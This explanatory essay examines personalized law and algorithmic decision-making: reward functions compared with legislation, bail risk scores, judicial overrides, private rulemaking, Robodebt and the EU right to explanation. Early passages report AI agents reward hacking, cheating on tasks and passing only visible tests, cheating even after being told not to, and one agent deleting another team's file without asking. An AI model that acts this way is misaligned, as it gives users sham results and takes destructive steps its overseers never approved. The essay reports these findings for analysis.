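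Developers train many AI systems with a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. It corresponds to the legislature's explicit objective. A speed limit of zero would be an example of what alignment researchers call reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. Because good reward functions are hard to write, developers also train systems on examples of human behavior, or on people's judgments of which answer is better. This resembles copying past judgments and has some of the same faults. The system can pick up biases its teachers share, and it has few examples to learn from for situations they rarely met.

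Legislators and AI developers are less alike in how they handle disagreement. A developer can simply choose what to reward, while legislators disagree in public and settle the matter by a vote. Developers face disagreement too, but Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that standard practices in AI development often hide or eliminate it, which can be especially harmful to marginalized groups. Developers may be able to learn from how legislatures handle disagreement.

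Legislatures can also amend their objectives. If a traffic system set every speed limit at zero, lawmakers would notice the same day and change the weights, but they might take years to notice limits that were slightly too low on certain roads. Developers can retrain a system as well, but an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, may delete a file or send a payment before anyone sees the error.

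The last difference is that a law binds people, who respond to it. An AI system can exploit a badly stated goal, but under a microdirective the citizen can too. *To Thine Own Self Be True?* (Barry, Hatfield and Kominers, 2021) gives the example of Bob, who needs a new liver. A perfect medical test ranks patients in the queue by need, and Bob realizes that he can move up by drinking a bottle of champagne and making his liver worse. Everyone else waits longer, and Bob becomes more expensive to treat. A cruder rule, such as first come, first served, might have produced a better result.

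Bob actually makes himself sicker, but people can also disguise their circumstances. If Uber offered lower fares to customers who cared most about price, a rider could seem price-sensitive by repeatedly checking the fare for her usual trip without booking. Barry and his co-authors conclude that a personalized law will work as designed only if it is incentive compatible, meaning nobody it governs has a reason to change her behavior. They think this is exceedingly hard to achieve.

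Their requirement is stricter than a traffic system needs. If a driver knew that careful driving would earn her a higher limit, she might drive carefully, as the state would want. She might also try to get the higher limit by letting an experienced friend log in to her car. People also evade crude rules, as economists have found by studying mergers that fall just below notification thresholds. A program without a fixed threshold would prevent that trick, though companies would look for others.

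Casey and Niblett suggest keeping some tax directives secret until the taxpayer has acted, which would make the directives harder to exploit. But voters need some disclosure to oversee officials, and Barry and his co-authors note that this disclosure can also help people manipulate the law. They still expect personalized law to be a valuable tool.

### The case for a vague instruction

In "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment", the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield drew the opposite lesson from law. They compared a reward function to a contract, which never covers everything that might happen. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote down. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers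 to build machines that could fill such gaps the way people do, instead of trying to write a complete contract.

John Nay carried the idea further in "Law Informs Code" (2022), proposing that AI systems learn from legal standards and the many court decisions applying them. An open-ended duty, such as the duty to act loyally in a client's interest, can guide someone in a situation that its drafters never imagined. Casey and Niblett think a standard leaves gaps that a precise objective must fill, while Nay sees it as a good way to instruct a reader who already understands a great deal.

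Language models have made Nay's view much more practical. Casey and Niblett wrote in 2019 about algorithms that needed an objective in code. A legislature could now give a model the words "drive reasonably", a collection of past judgments and the current road conditions, and the model would propose a speed. Lawmakers can now get an answer without writing a formula, but they have to worry about whether the model will follow the purpose of their words.

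Current agents differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. It achieved the goal as stated, but most human employees would have known to ask first.

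The same tasks produced almost no cheating from one model and frequent cheating from another, so whether an instruction is adequate depends partly on the machine that receives it. These rates come from a small set of scenarios, though, and don't predict how a traffic system would behave.

How people describe success matters too. In experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. A government that judged its traffic system only by recorded accidents would be setting a similar test.

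Clearer instructions would solve only part of the problem. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reports that AI agents sometimes cheat after being told not to, even while referring to the instruction in their reasoning. So lawmakers would have to test how a system behaves as well as draft its objective carefully.

Even a perfectly faithful model would not resolve the disagreement about values. Given only the words "drive reasonably", one model might choose 48 km/h and another 60, and past cases could support either speed. The difference might come entirely from how much weight each model gave to safety relative to travel time, and Casey and Niblett wanted legislators to make that choice openly.

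## Who makes the rule, and who answers for it, when a machine fills it in?

Even when a legislature states its objective perfectly, other people still have much to decide. In their 2019 essay, Casey and Niblett acknowledged that people take part in every stage of building and assessing an algorithm. They thought administrative agencies were the most likely public source of personalized law, so officials and their contractors would probably make many of the choices described below.

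| Choice | What it means for a personal speed limit | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | How much delay to accept to prevent an injury | The legislature, or an agency acting under a statute |
| Data | Whether to use crash records, police stops or insurers' tracking data | The agency or its contractor |
| Model | How to turn a driver's record and the weather into a prediction | The agency's engineers or a private supplier |
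| Permitted error | Whether it is worse to set a limit too high or too low | The legislature or a regulator |
| Override | Whether someone may raise the limit for a driver rushing to a hospital | A police officer or a named official |
| Appeal | Whether a driver may challenge the limit itself or only the facts about her | A tribunal or a court |

A government could partly meet Pasquale's demand for someone responsible by putting a named person in charge of each choice. But when a limit turned out badly, the agency could blame the contractor's model and the contractor could blame the agency's data.

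### What a published objective explains

Casey and Niblett think their scheme would make lawmakers more accountable, because voters could read and criticize value judgments that legislators and judges can currently leave unstated.

That would be a real improvement, but a published objective does not explain an individual command. A driver could study the weights and still not know whether the system had misread the weather or confused her with someone else.

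Casey and Niblett think it is a mistake to demand that algorithms explain their reasoning. They call the human brain "even more of a black box" and suspect that judges' written opinions often justify decisions made on other grounds. Trial judges also issue many orders without a written opinion. Casey and Niblett want governments to disclose the human side of the process instead: how officials chose the objective and the data, how programmers pursued that objective, and how the system performed in audits.

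Those disclosures would help a legislator or a journalist judge the system as a whole, but they would help the driver much less, because a system that is accurate for most people can still make a mistake in her case.

### The evidence from bail

The bail study that Casey and Niblett rely on used records of several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on defendants whom judges had released. It used each person's age, charges and criminal record, but not race, to predict who would miss a court date. The study's main results count a missed court date as a crime, because New York judges were supposed to consider only the risk of flight.

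Comparing the program with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. But some judges were more lenient than others, although they heard similar cases. The researchers therefore started with the people whom lenient judges had released and used the program to pick which of them it would jail, riskiest first, until the share jailed matched a stricter judge's. They could check these picks because they knew how everyone in the group had behaved after release.

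A broader simulation estimated the behavior of jailed defendants from that of released defendants with similar records. By this estimate, using the program could cut crime by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by about 42% without increasing crime. These figures depend on the two groups being alike in ways the records do not show. If judges jailed people partly for something they noticed in court, such as a threat, the estimates would be too favorable to the program.

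The program also reduced racial disparities, which Casey and Niblett take as a sign that algorithms can reduce bias. They add that an algorithm's bias is probably easier to correct than a person's. But they acknowledge that records of new crimes also reflect whom the police watch and whom prosecutors charge. An algorithm that ignores race can still produce unequal results through other facts that correlate with race. Casey and Niblett think lawmakers have to decide how much equality matters as part of the objective, and that personalization will stall if lawmakers refuse. They reject the usual description of these unequal results as a conflict between accuracy and fairness.

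Good data can also run out. If an algorithm replaced the judges, lenient judges would no longer release defendants whom stricter judges would jail, so the system would lose its evidence of which of those defendants were safe to release. Casey and Niblett suggest that the state might have to randomize some decisions so that the system could keep learning. An official would then have to answer for any crime committed by someone released to gather data. Collecting the data also raises questions for lawmakers, such as whether citizens must consent and whether the government should pay them.

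A prediction of risk is also an incomplete basis for a decision. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if a judge does not intervene, but not how intervening would change that. Cash bail might prevent one high-risk defendant from reoffending, make no difference to another, and cause a third to commit a crime he would not otherwise have committed. Imai and his co-authors want decision makers to assign a value to each of these possibilities, including the harm of detaining someone who would have committed no crime. Setting those values means choosing which errors to permit, and a more accurate risk score would not settle that choice.

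### What happens when judges receive a score

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a program's decisions, but courts that use risk scores normally give them to a judge as advice. Casey and Niblett say that how far people should defer to an algorithm depends on the kind of error. They say people should correct obvious mistakes, such as a program misidentifying an object in a picture, but be more careful when a result merely seems odd, because the algorithm may have found a real pattern that people missed. Casey and Niblett would keep intervention to a minimum where the aim is to bind the government in advance or overcome human bias.

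A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and criminal history, improved bail decisions. Court employees gave the judge a printout of the score only if the case number ended in an even digit, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed interim data on about 1,900 cases. The judge's decisions differed from the assessment's recommendation in 30% of cases when she had not seen it and in about 25% when she had, but seeing it did not make her decisions more accurate.

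The researchers also estimated that the score, deciding alone, would have done worse than the judge, largely by requiring cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it. Kleinberg and colleagues' program was far more elaborate than a points system, so this result does not refute their findings, but it shows that a government cannot assume the algorithm it buys will perform like the one in the best-known study.

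Judges in Utah may have erred in the other direction. According to figures from Imai and colleagues, they required cash bail in about 80% of the cases where the score recommended release without it, and still did so in 72% when they could see the recommendation. The judges worked from written files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. Casey and Niblett could fairly cite this practice against critics who compare algorithms with a judge who listens to both sides and gives reasons.

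*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail in a large mid-Atlantic city, provides the strongest support for limiting overrides. When judges there overrode the algorithm, 90% did worse than it would have at the same release rate, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

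The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm did not use. A rule against overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but waste the knowledge of the best. An agency could record every override, compare the results and give more freedom to officials whose overrides worked well, though it would be rewarding them only for the outcomes it had chosen to measure.

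That limitation matters more in sentencing, where judges have several legitimate aims. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences after receiving risk scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. If judges had strictly followed the recommendations, fewer people would have gone to prison, but young people would have received longer sentences. A judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think his age is a good reason for leniency.

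A score can also make judges less fair. In a 2020 study summarized in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, risk information led judges to impose harsher sentences on relatively poor defendants but not on affluent ones. An audit of the algorithm alone would miss this effect, so auditors also need to examine the decisions people make with it.

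### Leaving the rules to private companies

The legal scholar Andrew Verstein, in *Privatizing Personalized Law*, argues that private bodies are often the best ones to make personalized rules. His essay appeared in the same 2019 symposium as Casey and Niblett's. Stock exchanges already write and enforce rules for traders, and some of those rules depend on who the trader is. A commodities exchange may let a farmer hold more futures contracts than a speculator, because the farmer needs them to insure against a fall in prices.

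Verstein thinks companies have several advantages. Google already collects data on where its users drive and could send them speed limits through the same connection. Americans also seem more willing to share personal data with businesses than with the government. An exchange can compensate a trader for a stricter limit by charging her less. Outsiders cannot easily copy a complicated algorithm without its data, so a company could profit from a good set of rules and would have a reason to invest in one.

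Secrecy would make the company much harder to hold to account. Verstein would tolerate opaque speed limits if drivers received their own commands and someone could audit the software when necessary. That leaves open who could order an audit and who would see the results. He also acknowledges that people learn the law from one another. When Mary gets a ticket for driving at 66 miles per hour, her friend Todd learns something about his own limit only if it is the same as hers. With personal limits, Todd could not tell whether Mary's ticket was a mistake, and she would find it harder to recruit him to complain about the law.

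Private rules get their authority from consent, which Verstein admits is weak for roads. A trader who dislikes an exchange's rules may be able to use another exchange, but a driver with only one road to her house cannot refuse its speed limit. Verstein's argument is therefore much stronger for exchanges than for speed limits, the example that made microdirectives famous.

Casey and Niblett are warier of private suppliers. A company might favor its business partners, give some people advance access to the code, or conceal how it reached its results to keep competitors out. A supplier can also pursue only part of the law's aim, as when copyright owners build software to look for infringement without accounting for lawful uses. Casey and Niblett expect private systems to spread before legislatures respond, so they want governments to step in early.

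### Robodebt

Public ownership does not guarantee accountability either. In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began using an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly understated their earnings. Robodebt is a good test of who answers when an automated public decision goes wrong, but its failure is not evidence of how well modern systems predict, because it used a crude formula and no machine learning.

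The process took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The formula would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. The department would then ask her to prove that she had not underreported her income, and demand repayment if she could not.

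The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. In its 2023 report, a royal commission, which is a formal public inquiry, called the Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the passage in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

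The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The royal commission found that the proposal sent to Cabinet ministers in 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In 2017 the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The scheme continued until shortly after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law.

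The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The agency found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled other officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The agency cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in early 2015 and later prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court could not hear key admissions they had made to investigators.

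Taxpayers therefore bore most of the cost, and the two adverse findings were for deceiving colleagues and a watchdog, not for choosing a bad formula. The case supports Casey and Niblett's view that disclosure should focus on the human process, since a plain description of the formula and the legal advice might have stopped the scheme in Cabinet. But disclosure works only if officials tell the truth or outsiders can check what they say. The Ombudsman was misled about a simple calculation, and would have found a machine-learning model much harder to check.

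People who received microdirectives before they acted would at least not face an unexpected bill for payments made years earlier. But a wrong command could still do harm on the day it arrived, and they would have little time to object.

### The right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A personal speed limit would probably qualify, because it would impose a legal duty based on the driver's behavior and location. A member state could authorize such limits by statute, but the statute would have to include suitable safeguards for drivers' rights, not just set an objective and order everyone to obey the machine.

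In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what people can demand to know about automated assessments of them. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her finances as too weak. The agency said it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

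The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the agency had actually used her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

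Under this ruling, a driver could ask which facts had produced her limit of 51.2 miles per hour. The agency might answer that the limit would have been 55 on a dry road, or 53 if she had been driving for 20 years. She could use that answer to spot a mistake about her experience, which she could not do from the published objective. The agency could probably generate such answers automatically, so the duty to give them need not make microdirectives unworkable.

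The regulation would be more of an obstacle to Casey and Niblett's idea of withholding tax directives until the taxpayer has acted, because it requires organizations to tell people about automated decision-making and the logic involved. Governments can restrict that duty by law, but only where the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

Involving an official would not necessarily avoid these duties. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the same court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. An agency whose staff almost always approved the computer's recommendation might face the same argument.

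Enforcing the right can take years. The Austrian woman won a final order for an explanation in October 2019, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce it, and the European court did not rule until February 2025. A driver who receives a new limit every few minutes would need a much faster remedy, such as an official who could correct her record the same day.

Under the ruling, an agency would have to explain how its system arrived at 51.2, but it would not have to justify the weight the legislature had given to safety over travel time. A driver who accepted every fact about herself but still thought the limit was too low would have to complain to her representatives.
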